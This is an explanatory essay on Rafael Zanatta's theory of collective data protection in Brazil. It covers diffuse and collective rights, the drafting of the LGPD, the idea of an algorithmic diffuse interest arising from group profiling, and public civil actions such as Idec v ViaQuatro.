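# Rafael Zanatta's theory of collective data protection and its use for AI governance

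## Collective rights in Brazilian law before and after the data protection law

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. It mostly gives people individual rights, such as the rights to ask which records a company holds about them, correct errors and object to some uses. The Brazilian lawyer Rafael Zanatta argues in his theory of collective data protection that an organisation can also violate people's data rights in ways that only a group can contest. In his account, much of the harm comes from sorting people into statistical groups that they never see, and individual control over records does not address it. He sees data protection as a bundle in which individual and collective rights coexist, and he bases this view on a body of Brazilian law some thirty years older than the country's data protection statute.

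Zanatta trained in law and has worked at the law school of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, the research centre InternetLab, Idec (the Brazilian Institute of Consumer Defence, a non-profit where he led the digital rights programme) and Data Privacy Brasil, the research association that he co-directs. The main text of his theory is *A proteção coletiva dos dados pessoais no Brasil* (2023). The book grew out of a doctoral thesis of the same title (2022), which he defended at the University of São Paulo in February 2023. The degree was in environmental science, and one of his starting questions was whether the fair circulation of data resembles the protection of an environment. He knew the people who drafted the data protection law, and at Idec he helped to prepare one of the lawsuits that he analyses. He presents this closeness as an advantage because it gave him experience and access to sources.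 It also makes him an interested party, though he reports that the documents contradicted his hypothesis on one important point, the attitude of business to collective lawsuits.

### Three classes of right

Classical civil procedure assumes that claimants defend their own rights. In the 1970s, Italian scholars such as Mauro Cappelletti studied interests that belong to everybody and to nobody exclusively, but their reform proposals failed in Italy. Brazilian professors of procedure, including Ada Pellegrini Grinover and Kazuo Watanabe, reworked these ideas, allied with public prosecutors and secured two statutes. The Public Civil Action Law, *Lei nº 7.347, de 24 de julho de 1985* (1985), created the public civil action, a lawsuit to protect such interests. The Consumer Defence Code of 1990 defined the categories of collective rights.

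Article 81 of the Code recognises three classes of right that a plaintiff may defend collectively:

- A diffuse right is indivisible, meaning that nobody can satisfy it for one holder without satisfying it for all. Its holders are an indeterminate set of people linked only by circumstances, such as everyone exposed to a misleading advertisement.
- A collective right in the strict sense is also indivisible, but its holders share a legal relationship, with each other or with the opposing party. The pupils of one school are an example.
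- Homogeneous individual rights are separate personal claims with a common origin, such as the claims that follow a plane crash. Each victim could sue alone; the Code allows one lawsuit for all of them.

Courts applied the scheme early. In 1991 the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for federal statutes, heard a case that federal prosecutors had brought over imported meat suspected of contamination from Chernobyl. The court rejected the argument that each consumer could protect her own right. It treated the right as diffuse because toxic meat was a problem for everyone, whether or not they had signed a contract.

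These categories are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. In 1997 the Supreme Federal Court, which rules on the constitution, let São Paulo prosecutors challenge a private school's unlawful fee increase, but its justices disagreed about which kind of right was involved. Two saw a collective right in the strict sense, while Celso de Mello saw homogeneous individual rights. Watanabe thought the debate pointless in that form, arguing that the classification depends on what the plaintiff asks for. If the prosecutors had sought refunds, each family would have had its own divisible claim. But they sought an order to bring the school's fees into line with the rules, which could only benefit the pupils as a group.

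André Roque, who teaches civil procedure at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, applies this approach to data in *A tutela coletiva dos dados pessoais* (2019). He first asks whether separate lawsuits could deliver the remedy without necessarily affecting other holders of the right. If so, the rights are homogeneous individual rights. If not, he asks whether a legal relationship already defined the group. The right is collective in the strict sense if one did, and diffuse if only circumstances formed the group. He uses this test to classify three data cases.

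| What the plaintiff asks for | Divisible? | Prior legal relationship? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for people whose data a company leaked | Yes | Does not matter | Homogeneous individual |
| An order that a company correct its handling of its customers' data | No | Yes, between the customers and the company | Collective in the strict sense |
| An order that a public authority correct improper processing that affects everyone in a locality | No | No | Diffuse |

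Data protection as a subject therefore belongs to no single class. Roque gives the example of a polluting factory, which can simultaneously harm residents' diffuse right to a sound environment, its workers' strictly collective right to health and the separate livelihoods of local fishermen. Similarly, one data leak could support both a divisible claim for damages and an indivisible demand that the company secure its database. Zanatta agrees that sorting data rights into classes in the abstract is useless. Roque goes further and has suggested that Brazil keep only the distinction between divisible and indivisible requests.

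That would simplify matters, but cases would still depend on how the rights are classified. Homogeneous claims may proceed together only if the common questions outweigh the individual ones, and according to Watanabe, the rights become less homogeneous as their cause becomes more remote. Zanatta says technology companies have used this to argue that people experience a data violation differently, so nothing collective remains and each person who feels wronged should sue alone.

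### Who may sue, whom a judgment binds and where the money goes

Article 5 of the Public Civil Action Law allows only certain public bodies and private associations to bring a public civil action, so individuals cannot bring one. The public bodies are the Public Prosecutor's Office, an independent state body that handles many of these actions as well as criminal cases; the Public Defender's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer and which Congress added in 2007; and federal, state and municipal governments and their agencies. An association must have existed for at least a year and have a relevant purpose in its statutes, but a judge can waive the one-year requirement if the social interest is clear.

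In Roque's view, the Public Defender's Office could bring a data case for the customers of a telephone company, since some of them will be poor, but not for the buyers of a luxury car brand. Courts have denied standing to associations whose statutes claim every collective interest, and he expects this to matter for data, which cuts across many areas of law. He would make one exception to the bar on individuals bringing collective suits, for a remote town where the posts of prosecutor and public defender are vacant, no association exists and the local government itself is misusing data.

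Unlike the other plaintiffs, the Public Prosecutor's Office can open a civil inquiry and demand documents from any public or private body. Anyone who withholds technical data indispensable to the lawsuit commits a crime punishable by one to three years in prison. In data cases, these powers may matter more than the right to sue, because the evidence is usually on the defendant's servers. Associations do not have to advance court costs, and they owe none if they lose, unless they acted in bad faith.

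A plaintiff can seek money or an order requiring the defendant to do or stop doing something, which the judge can enforce with a daily fine. The reach of the judgment depends on the class of right, as Santos (2005) explains in *Amplitude da coisa julgada nas ações coletivas*. A judgment on a diffuse right binds everyone, and a judgment on a strictly collective right binds the whole group. In both classes, if a suit fails for lack of evidence, any authorised body may sue again with new evidence. A judgment on homogeneous individual rights extends to all victims only if their side wins, so people who took no part in a failed collective suit keep their claims. In 1997 Congress confined these effects to the territory of the court that gave the judgment, a limit better suited to local harms, such as a polluted river, than to harms involving a national database. The Supreme Federal Court struck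 down the limit in 2021.

Damages for a diffuse or strictly collective injury go into a public fund rather than to individuals. A council manages the fund, and its members include the Public Prosecutor's Office and community representatives. Under *Lei nº 9.008, de 21 de março de 1995* (1995), the purpose of the federal fund, the Diffuse Rights Defence Fund, is to repair damage to the environment, to consumers and to other diffuse and collective interests. Victims with homogeneous individual rights can collect their own compensation. If some of them never come forward, a plaintiff body can enforce the judgment collectively and the proceeds go to the fund, so a company that harms a million people by a trivial amount each may still have to pay.

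### How the data protection law joined this system

The system covered personal data well before 2018. Article 43 of the Consumer Defence Code gave consumers the right to see and correct the files that credit bureaus and shops kept on them, and it limited negative entries to five years. It also declared consumer databases entities "of public character", which in Zanatta's view already mixed private entitlements with public regulation. Before there was a data protection statute, prosecutors also challenged a 2007 rule that would have put tracking chips in all new vehicles. In 2009 a federal judge in São Paulo ruled that the chips could not be compulsory.

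The General Data Protection Law (LGPD), *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), opens with an aim framed around the individual, which is to protect the liberty, privacy and free development of the personality of the natural person. Two short provisions address collective rights. Article 22 allows data subjects to defend their interests and rights in court "individually or collectively", as the relevant legislation provides. Article 42 makes those who break the law liable for the damage they cause, including collective damage, and its paragraph 3 permits collective lawsuits for reparation of that collective damage.

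Neither provision has its own procedure. The LGPD contains no list of plaintiffs, no rule on whom a judgment binds and no fund; the words "relevant legislation" bring in the procedures of the 1985 law and the 1990 Code. Zanatta traces article 22 to article 7 of the first public draft, which the Ministry of Justice put out for consultation in 2010. That draft named the two older statutes. The final text replaced their names with a general reference but otherwise kept the substance. However, a principle of responsibility that mentioned collective damage was dropped from the 2015 draft.

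Zanatta found no direct opposition to collective lawsuits in the 794 contributions to the first consultation, and practically none in the second consultation of 2015, although he had expected companies to fight article 22. He offers two explanations. Collective litigation had been entrenched since the early 1990s and nobody could realistically reverse it, and businesses cared more about other changes, chiefly looser rules on consent and a narrower definition of personal data. Existing law suggests a simpler reason as well. Since 1990 the Public Civil Action Law had covered "any other diffuse or collective interest", so deleting article 22 would have gained companies little. Their silence is weak evidence that they accepted a collective view of data, because they still contested what the procedure would apply to.

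Some business associations even used the existing protection of collective rights to argue against a data protection authority, which the first draft of the law also proposed. SindiTelebrasil, the association of the large telecoms companies, wanted every mention of the authority removed. It argued that Brazil needed no new body because consumer agencies and the Public Prosecutor's Office already defended individual and collective rights, including diffuse ones. The pay-television association added that an authority would be costly and complex, and the direct marketing lobby took the same position. Zanatta thinks this distorts the purpose of collective lawsuits, and his argument is stronger. A specialised authority can employ staff to investigate technically difficult uses of data without waiting, as a court must, for someone to sue.

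Most private firms dropped their opposition to a single regulator around 2014 and 2015, when they came to see it as a source of legal certainty, but telecoms companies remained opposed. In June 2018 seven business associations joined 19 civil society organisations, nine academic bodies and the Public Prosecutor's Office of the Federal District in calling for an independent authority. Congress added the national data protection authority, the ANPD, to the LGPD through *Lei nº 13.853, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), and the authority was set up in 2020. The ANPD enforces the LGPD administratively, by inspecting organisations and imposing sanctions. In Roque's reading, it may also bring collective actions, because the Code lets public bodies sue even when they have no legal personality.

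### The reverse of the European route

Europe, unlike Brazil, developed data protection law before collective actions. Zanatta counts more than forty years of data protection law in European countries, but the European Union harmonised collective actions for consumers only with Directive 2020/1828 of 25 November 2020 (his book misprints the number as 2020/1818). Its drafters acknowledged that procedures varied widely and that some member states had no collective action at all. Zanatta finds no exact equivalent of Brazil's public civil action in the United Kingdom, Italy or Germany.

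Brazil debated data protection for decades before it passed a general law. In 1976 the military government announced Renape, a plan to unify the civil records of the whole population. Data-processing professionals and the bar association protested, and a first data protection bill followed in 1977. It failed, as did its successors in the 1980s. By the time Congress passed a general law, the LGPD, lawyers had been litigating diffuse rights for three decades. Zanatta sees this as a benefit of the delay, because the law could start from the accepted premise that some violations affect more than the individual.

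The drawback was that, with no data protection authority in place until 2020, much of the enforcement depended on public civil actions, heard by judges who often knew little about data. Zanatta considers this lack of understanding the main obstacle. He writes that Brazil's procedural instruments are well advanced, but that the country lacks a worked-out account of why a given use of data injures a group.

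## Why Zanatta holds that profiling creates collective interests

Zanatta tries to supply the missing account. He starts from three premises: data are relational, the consequences of using them are always social, and consent and individual rights do not adequately protect the interests at stake. His contribution is to connect these premises, which he does not present as new, to the Brazilian law of diffuse rights.

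Data are relational in the sense that a record about one person becomes useful when someone compares it with records about other people. Zanatta takes this point partly from the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, who describes a piece of data as the digital transcription of a relation between a person and her surroundings. He also cites *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, in which the legal scholar Viljoen (2021) develops the idea through a hypothetical case about two men with the same tattoo.

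Adam, a former gang member who regrets his past, uploads photographs of his tattoos to a social platform and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the platform, uses the pictures to develop recognition software and supplies it to the police, who detain Ben because he has the same tattoo. Adam shared his data willingly and approves of how the company used it. Stronger rights for Adam would therefore not help Ben, who may never have given the company any data.

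Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical, and the relation between Adam and everyone who shares his tattoo horizontal. Data law mostly regulates vertical relations. Ben's interest in what Adam discloses may be weak in any single case, but such interests recur throughout the data economy, and individual rights cannot represent them. Cambridge Analytica likewise obtained the profiles of some 87 million Facebook users through about 270,000 people who installed an app.

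Zanatta's premise that the consequences of data use are *always* social is stronger than he needs. A doctor who consults one patient's file hardly affects anyone else. His argument works if profiling has social consequences, and the tattoo story shows that it can.

Zanatta draws on the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà to argue that individual rights are weak. In 1973 Rodotà criticised an approach then under discussion in Britain that relied on administrative supervision and individual rights of access. He thought relying on these rights was as short-sighted as relying on consent. People who must hand over data to receive a public service cannot effectively contest the arrangement individually, so he wanted the law to treat each person as a member of a group or class. Rouvroy is harsher and regards individual control over data as a façade that makes mass profiling appear legal. Zanatta uses her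 criticism but keeps individual rights in his bundle.

### How profiling forms a group

Group profiling means sorting people into statistically derived categories and using those categories to predict or influence their behaviour. Zanatta bases his technical account on the work of the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky. Hildebrandt describes a process in which an organisation records and aggregates data, searches them for patterns, interprets the patterns, checks them against new data and applies the resulting profiles to people. The search can find correlations that nobody was looking for. The organisation wants reliable predictions and does not need to know why they hold.

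Clustering is one way to find the patterns. An algorithm divides a database into subgroups of statistically similar members, without anyone defining the subgroups beforehand. Zanatta imagines an analysis of the dating app Tinder that picks out users who are alone at Christmas, at New Year and on Valentine's Day.

Association rules, by contrast, take the form "if A and B are true, then C is true with probability P", and the analyst estimates P from past cases. Zarsky described Amazon's recommendations in these terms in 2002. If earlier buyers of books on privacy also bought similar records, Amazon can predict the musical taste of the next person who looks for such a book.

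Hildebrandt calls a profile of this kind non-distributive, because it can be true of a group without being true of each member. In a distributive profile, every member has the attribute, as all single women are unmarried. A non-distributive profile gives only a probability that a member has it, and organisations commonly use such profiles in insurance, customer management, price discrimination and automated decisions in the justice system. The mathematician David-Olivier Jaquet-Chiffelle adds that a profile built from a person's own data is more reliable than one deduced from other people's data, although the second kind, on which Ben's detention was based, makes full use of generalisation.

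### The algorithmic diffuse interest

People in a cluster usually have no earlier connection with each other. The Brazilian researchers Pedro Bastos Lobo Martins and David Hosni point out that an algorithm can put someone in a group she could not have imagined, which makes her rights hard to exercise. Zanatta argues that the grouping itself gives these strangers a shared legal interest, which he calls an "algorithmic diffuse interest" or "correlational diffuse interest". In his view, they share it because they all undergo the same analysis of a mass of data that includes their own, and because their data help to produce further profiles that later influence their behaviour.

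Zanatta's main example is a free music app with thousands of users. A software component in the app collects metadata (information about the phone and its use, not the content of messages), including the device's identifier, whether it is an iPhone or a Samsung, and its location as detected by Bluetooth beacons. Another company receives these data and builds advertising profiles without using names or telephone numbers. It might place some of the users in the category "low-income people who visit sex shops" and use the label against them in a way that offends their dignity. The users do not know each other, and they do not know that their phones are sending the metadata. Zanatta holds that they still share a diffuse interest, which prosecutors, public defenders and associations can protect.

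Some illustrative numbers, which are not his, make the problem easier to see. Suppose the category contains 10,000 unnamed phones and the profile is right about 70% of their owners. It then misjudges 3,000 people. The available legal tools would do very different things for them:

| Tool | What it could reveal | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Access request by one owner | The data and label attached to her phone, if she can show which phone is hers | Nothing directly |
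| Correction request by one misjudged owner | Whether the company accepts that her label is wrong | Her own label, but not the rule or the other 2,999 errors |
| Collective action, with a civil inquiry beforehand | The rule, its error rate, who uses the category and whether it is a proxy for a trait such as race | The use of the category for all 10,000 phones |

If 100 of the misjudged owners had their labels removed, 2,900 errors would remain among 9,900 phones, and the error rate would fall from 30% to about 29%. The other 7,000 people have nothing to correct, but they may be worse off because the label exposes something true about them. Individual requests are still useful, since one owner's successful access request could be the first evidence that the category exists.

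Zanatta takes his analysis of profiling from Hildebrandt and Zarsky, and he credits the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt with the idea that an algorithm can create a group whose members suffer a collective violation. His own contribution is to connect this analysis to the Consumer Defence Code, by treating membership of the same algorithmic category as the kind of circumstance that links the holders of a diffuse right. This is a modest theoretical step, but it is useful because it would let existing bodies sue under existing procedure.

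The concept is not yet precise. Under Zanatta's definition, group profiling itself creates the interest, but in the app example the interest appears only after someone uses the category to people's detriment. These accounts are consistent if everyone in a profile has an interest in fair treatment and only abusive use violates it. The definition also assumes that the people affected contributed data. Ben need not have contributed any, yet it would be strange to exclude him. It therefore seems better to treat contributing data as a common feature of these cases, not a requirement.

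Zanatta also says that the interest is diffuse whether or not a legal relationship already existed. Under the Code, however, a prior relationship would normally make the right collective in the strict sense. This mismatch matters little in his example because the users have no evident contract with the company that profiles them. It would matter more if a bank profiled its own customers, but a court could still treat the right as indivisible.

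The algorithmic diffuse interest is part of Zanatta's wider explanation of why the individual and collective sides of data protection are in tension in Brazil. He organises this explanation around four "vectors" of interpretation: the dual character of data protection since its origins, the earlier growth of diffuse rights in Brazilian law, the contest over the drafting of the LGPD, and public interest litigation. The vectors are mainly a way of ordering the history, and one can accept all four without accepting the concept.

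### Brasscom and the words "if identified"

There seems to be little published criticism of the concept itself. But companies had contested its foundations before Congress passed the LGPD, arguing that the law should not cover data that identify nobody. In the 2015 consultation, internet and telecoms companies claimed that decisions based on anonymised data violated no individual's privacy. RELX Group, a data and analytics company, called the risk of re-identification insignificant. Academics and civil society groups answered that anonymisation is always reversible. Zanatta supports them with an estimate that gender, date of birth and postcode together could identify 63% of people in the United States.

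The Ministry of Justice moved much closer to the critics' position. Its 2015 draft allowed the law to treat data used to form a person's behavioural profile as personal data, "even if not identified". This would have covered the owners of the unnamed phones.

In 2016 Brasscom, the association of information technology companies, sought a much narrower law. In a document delivered by hand to members of the Chamber of Deputies special committee considering the bill, it argued that personal data should mean only data that identify a natural person exactly and precisely. It said a broad definition would bring nearly all data from human activity under the law and hold back new businesses. As an example, it said that knowing someone likes sport or literature is not enough to identify that person or affect her privacy.

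That is plausible for an isolated fact, but profiling makes predictions by combining many such facts, as the music app does. Idec and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of civil society organisations founded in June 2016, answered Brasscom point by point that December. In an open letter the next month, the network argued that companies often don't need to identify anyone precisely to profile people, because they construct virtual personas and fit people into them. It also warned that profiles tend to reinforce social inequality and discrimination against minorities.

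The committee held 11 public hearings and two international seminars, and Brasscom did not get its narrow definition. But the provision on profiles, article 12, paragraph 2 of the LGPD, changed from "even if not identified" to "if identified". It now says that data used to form the behavioural profile of a particular natural person may count as personal data if that person is identified. Zanatta could not establish exactly when the wording changed.

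He calls the change subtle and concludes that the law did not give in to the business lobby. That conclusion is too generous for this paragraph of the law, because the new wording, read literally, excludes the people the earlier wording would have protected.

Zanatta argues against the literal reading because the opening sentence of article 12 brings anonymised data back under the law if someone can reverse the anonymisation with reasonable efforts. He adds that the law protects people rather than information, and that leaving profiles unprotected would be incompatible with the LGPD as a whole, given how central profiling is to machine learning. His strongest argument is the one about reasonable efforts, since a company that keeps a device identifier may well be able to trace the owner. This argument is weaker if the company has kept only aggregate statistics. A literal reading would also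 make the paragraph nearly redundant, because data about an identified person are personal data anyway. However, the committee removed wording that expressly covered unidentified people, and a court could treat the removal as deliberate. Zanatta acknowledges that the legal debate remains open.

His more basic reply is that identification is the wrong test. He adopts a comparison from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which each sardine thinks the net is meant for it, although the fishermen want the whole shoal. Advertisers likewise look for types of customer and don't care which particular people belong to them. Following Wachter and Mittelstadt, Zanatta wants better ways to challenge profiles that companies build from anonymous or other people's data and then apply to identifiable individuals. He considers it unworkable to give each person control over anonymous data. His objection to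 the identification test is a good argument about what the law should cover, but it does not by itself establish what article 12 covers now.

### Harm, useful generalisations and who speaks for the group

A company can admit that it profiled people and still deny that anybody suffered concrete harm. Zanatta treats this defence as one of two weak points in collective claims against profiling; the other is anonymisation. He discusses *Lloyd v Google*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in November 2021. Richard Lloyd sought £750 for each of the millions of iPhone users whom Google had tracked without consent in 2011 and 2012, arguing that all had lost control over their data. The court refused to presume the same damage for everyone, since the users' habits and the data involved differed. Defence lawyers in Brazil now cite the judgment against claims for collective moral damages, which compensate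 an injury to the community rather than to named victims.

Zanatta recommends that plaintiffs avoid the problem by seeking removal of the unlawful act, a court order that ends an illegal practice without requiring proof of damage. In the phone example, a prosecutor would not have to measure the harm to each of the 10,000 owners. She would still have to show that the category was illegal, which could reopen the dispute over article 12. The Superior Court of Justice awards collective moral damages only for an unjust and intolerable injury to the community. A demeaning sexual label might meet that standard, but a category of football fans probably would not.

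Many generalisations are also useful. Zarsky notes that profiles save insurers the cost of gathering more information about new customers. The insurance industry criticised the non-discrimination principle in the 2015 draft because its work depends on assessing risk, and Abranet, an internet industry association, asked for a distinction between positive and unlawful discrimination. Hildebrandt accepts that generalisation is an ordinary and desirable part of civic life. She is concerned about networks of machines that build profiles and act on them without human intervention or awareness.

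Zanatta objects to abusive uses of profiling, not to profiling itself. One of his examples is an algorithm that infers emotional fragility from photo filters, song lyrics and searches for tranquillisers. If this group is also more likely to drink, he considers it abusive to bombard its members with alcohol advertisements every day. The same inference could direct people to medical help, so the wrong here lies largely in the use. His examples cover demeaning labels, exploited weaknesses and discrimination by proxy. Each is persuasive, but together they do not provide a test that a judge could apply to an insurer's price categories.

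Under Brazilian law, a prosecutor may act for the holders of a diffuse right even if they do not know about each other. Zanatta's concept can therefore apply to a cluster of phone owners who do not know they are a group and cannot decide together how to use a right. The cluster does not have to be a community with a will of its own, like a family or a nation, which can hold a right as a group.

People in the same category may want different things, which is a harder problem. Some phone owners might welcome discounts that others find humiliating, just as Adam approves of the software that harms Ben. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to weigh these conflicting interests. Zanatta relies on prosecutors, public defenders and associations, and recommends civil inquiries that allow participation and use reverse engineering to learn how a profile works. These inquiries could uncover a category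 that no user would find alone. But the people in it do not choose who represents them, and someone must suspect the category exists before an inquiry can begin.

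## What collective lawsuits over data have achieved

Plaintiffs who challenge an abusive use of data mainly choose between asking a court for an order and asking for money. Under Article 497 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure, a court can order the removal of the unlawful act without proof of damage or fault. Plaintiffs who seek money usually ask for collective moral damages, which also serve to punish the defendant. Brazilian jurists also discuss "social damages", a category that the civil lawyer Antônio Junqueira de Azevedo proposed for conduct that lowers a whole society's security or quality of life, but the plaintiffs in the main data cases asked for collective moral damages.

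Zanatta wrote about collective data claims with the lawyer Michel Souza in 2019. In his 2023 book, he prefers court orders to compensation because judges tend to demand strict proof of concrete harm once a plaintiff describes damage as suffered by each person separately, and the harm from misusing data is often hard to price. A plaintiff can also seek an order early to stop an illegal practice.

Zanatta's evidence comes from selected public civil actions from 2012 to 2022, which he read to learn how plaintiffs described the wrong, what tactics they used and what they obtained. He does not calculate how often plaintiffs win or compare prosecutors with associations, and he leaves out labour cases. He can therefore explain why a judge rejected a particular claim, but not which tactics generally work. He also has ties to the two facial analysis cases he treats as models. He helped Idec prepare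 one, and Data Privacy Brasil took part in the planning meetings for the other.

### Idec v ViaQuatro

In early 2018, ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, announced "interactive digital doors" that displayed advertisements on the platforms. A lens with a sensor counted the people looking at the screen and estimated their age, their gender and whether they seemed happy, angry or neutral. A researcher from Lavits, a Latin American network of surveillance scholars, alerted Idec. Idec investigated for three months with Lavits and law students from the University of São Paulo, then sued on 30 August 2018.

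Idec compared the doors to a compulsory opinion survey. It asked the court to stop ViaQuatro from collecting such data without consent at seven stations. It also sought compensation for passengers and at least R$100 million for the fund. The LGPD was not yet in force, so Idec relied mainly on consumer law and a 2017 statute that protects users of public services.

ViaQuatro replied that it detected faces but did not recognise them. Its software analysed each image in the computer's memory and kept only anonymous statistics, so a passenger who watched advertisements on several days would count as a new person each time. The company concluded that it processed no personal data and needed no consent. This defence succeeded against three people who had brought their own suit a few months earlier. The judges in that case found no proof that ViaQuatro stored sensitive data or had harmed the claimants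 individually.

Idec focused less on storage than on whether a company could secretly use paying passengers for market research. In a technical opinion supporting Idec, the research institute IRIS argued that the law applies even to processing that lasts milliseconds and that the experts had not examined the system's servers or network traffic. The Alana Institute, a children's rights organisation, objected to the analysis of children's faces for advertising.

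On 14 September 2018, Judge Adriana Cardoso ordered ViaQuatro to suspend the camera system because it was unclear what the images were for and how the data was treated. Staff covered the lenses with black tape. In *Judgment* (2021), Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição prohibited ViaQuatro from capturing passengers' images or other data without prior consent and awarded R$100,000 in collective moral damages. She held that the company had not proved that it stored nothing, and that a potential injury to the community's values was enough for collective damages. She refused individual compensation because Idec had provided no basis for estimating each passenger's loss.

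Both sides appealed (Global Freedom of Expression, *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo*, 2022). On 10 May 2023, the São Paulo Court of Justice (TJSP) raised the award to R$500,000, and ViaQuatro could still appeal (Idec, 2023). The new award was 0.5% of what Idec had asked for. It came almost five years after the suit began, while the order to switch off the cameras had come after 15 days.

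### The Public Defenders against the Metro company

The Companhia do Metropolitano de São Paulo, the state-owned company that runs several other lines, planned a R$58 million camera system that could recognise faces. Public defenders and civil society groups began meeting in 2019 to plan a challenge. In February 2020 they brought a separate action only to obtain evidence, requesting 11 items. Judge Renata Barros Souto Maior ordered the company to produce documents on matters including the risks to passengers' data, the origin of the database and the financial consequences of a leak. According to Zanatta, this action established that the contract covered facial recognition and that the company had neither passengers' consent nor an impact report, which describes the risks of an organisation's data processing and how the organisation reduces them.

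The public civil action followed in March 2022. The state and federal public defenders, Idec and two other associations asked the court to prohibit facial recognition in the stations. They also sought at least R$42,798,438.63 in collective moral damages (Instituto Alana, 2022). They argued that the system would subject every passenger to identification and put Black people at particular risk, especially if the police later used the data. Unlike Idec in the ViaQuatro case, they did not ask for payments to individual passengers.

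The company said it was modernising existing surveillance, with computers helping staff notice suicide attempts, people on the tracks and abandoned objects. It described facial recognition as a minor function for rare cases, such as finding a missing person or someone who had committed a crime in the metro. It argued that searching for offenders was a matter of public security and fell outside the LGPD. It also warned that delay would deprive passengers of safer transport. These benefits are real, but most do not require identifying anyone.

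On 22 March 2022, Judge Cynthia Thomé let the company install the equipment but barred it from capturing and processing passengers' biometric data for facial recognition (TJSP, *Decisão*, 2022). The Rio Times reported that she allowed installation because the company had already invested heavily. In April an appeal judge, Maria Laura Tavares, refused to lift the ban, reasoning that it did not harm the company because facial recognition was not yet running and the cameras could still be renewed.

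Neither judge decided whether the system was illegal. Thomé was still handling the case in late July 2022, according to a further TJSP order, and there seems to be no published final judgment. Zanatta calls the case exemplary for its preparation and choice of requests, but so far it has resulted in a temporary ban that leaves the equipment in place.

### Why other plaintiffs won or lost

Six other cases in the book had more varied outcomes. The table classifies the right in each case as the plaintiffs or Zanatta did, or by the definitions in the Consumer Defence Code if neither classified it.

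| Case | Claim | Class of right | Remedy sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal District prosecutors v Lulu and Facebook | An app used men's Facebook data, without their consent, so that women could rate them | Diffuse and strictly collective | End the sharing, delete profiles, ban anonymous ratings; 20% of net profit in Brazil | Urgent order in December 2013, confirmed in January 2014; Lulu relaunched in 2015 without Facebook data |
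| Federal District prosecutors v Telefônica | The company used customers' locations for advertising | Strictly collective | Suspend the service and produce an impact report | Rejected; appeal failed in June 2020 |
| Federal prosecutors v Google | Gmail scanned messages for advertising without separate consent | Diffuse, in Zanatta's view | Stop until users consent; R$1 million | Rejected in January 2018; appeal undecided when Zanatta wrote |
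| Federal prosecutors v Microsoft and the federal government | Windows 10 collected data by default | Strictly collective, in Zanatta's view | Collect only with prior consent; R$10 million | Partial injunction; settlement with new privacy choices and R$2.5 million |
| Adecc v Facebook | A breach exposed the data of 50 million users | Unclear; Adecc alleged an injury to the community | Inform users and revise the terms; R$10 million | Dismissed in 2019 because Adecc could not sue |
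| Sigilo v Nubank | A bank used people's addresses for marketing without consent | Homogeneous individual and diffuse | Stop the practice; R$15,000 per consumer and R$10 million for the fund | Early urgent order, then rejection and penalties for bad faith |

Telefônica won largely because the judges looked at its contract with each customer. Prosecutors began to investigate its advertising service after a consultant who had worked with Cambridge Analytica told them how phone companies' data might be used in elections. The prosecutors had no evidence that a campaign had used the service. Telefônica said it chose who received the adverts itself and gave advertisers no personal data. It also said that 26 million of its 73 million customers had agreed to the use of their location, and that its masts located a phone only to within 100 metres to one kilometre. The trial judge accepted that customers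 had consented and that the system could not tell which clinic in a building someone was visiting. The appeal judges also called the prosecutors' allegations purely theoretical.

The prosecutors also demanded an impact report under the LGPD before the law was in force and before the ANPD had defined what such a report should contain. The trial judge said they could demand information but had to specify what they wanted. Zanatta considers the demand a tactical error, and the judge's objection seems sound. The reasoning about consent is weaker, because location profiles can discriminate against a group even when customers consent. But the prosecutors had not shown that Telefônica's profiles discriminated in this way.

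The Gmail case was a better opportunity to challenge the idea that consent is enough, because Google scanned messages to Gmail users from people who had no Gmail account and had never accepted its terms. A plaintiff in that position had some success in California in 2016, when the court rejected Google's argument that scanning for advertising was part of its ordinary business. In the Brazilian case, Google argued that no users had complained, that scanning also caught spam and viruses, and that anyone who felt wronged could sue individually. The judge found no invasion of privacy because users had accepted the policy, and he did not consider the people who wrote to them. By then Google had announced that it would stop scanning personal accounts to target advertisements, which removed part of the dispute.

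Federal prosecutors were better prepared against Microsoft. They had a technical study and an opinion from the government's consumer protection department, both critical of how Windows 10 obtained consent. The judge would not order Microsoft to stop collecting data by default, because she did not know whether Windows could work without the data, but she gave the company a month to provide a simple way to refuse. The settlement, signed in 2020, changed the installation screens. The prosecutors wanted to choose which projects would receive the R$2.5 million, but the judge sent it to the public fund, where it would be subject to public audit. In December 2021 the Justiça Federal de São Paulo, the federal court hearing the case, also ordered the federal government to pay R$100,000 because its consumer department had recognised the problem and failed to act. Zanatta thinks plaintiffs could use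 this ruling against the ANPD if it fails to enforce the law.

Adecc and Sigilo, the two associations in the table, struggled to show that they were entitled to represent consumers. A judge found Adecc's stated purposes too broad and saw no record of consistent work on collective interests. Sigilo did not investigate before suing Nubank over a Twitter post about a handwritten marketing letter, and the judge in that case concluded that Sigilo was a front for a law firm seeking fees. Zanatta takes no position on the finding of bad faith, but he thinks the hurried preparation and the demand for individual payouts damaged the case.

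Some data breaches cause enough shared harm to support a collective claim. In Rio de Janeiro, prosecutors obtained R$500,000 in collective moral damages from BV Financeira and other companies after customers' financial details stayed online for about three months. Adecc's case against Facebook was weaker because the company had informed its users promptly.

### Zanatta's advice to litigants

Zanatta advises plaintiffs to challenge practices that affect an indeterminate public and to ask for an order ending them. If they also want individual compensation, they should make it a separate request and explain which facts support it. Associations should conduct an "informal civil inquiry" before they sue, documenting the facts as a prosecutor would. He also wants them to find partners, because judges are more likely to doubt the motives of an organisation that acts alone.

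An investigation may make a lawsuit unnecessary. IRIS studied Drogaria Araújo, a pharmacy chain in Minas Gerais that gave discounts to customers who supplied their tax numbers, and took its findings to prosecutors. In December 2018, the state authorities fined the chain R$7 million, 14 times the damages in the ViaQuatro case.

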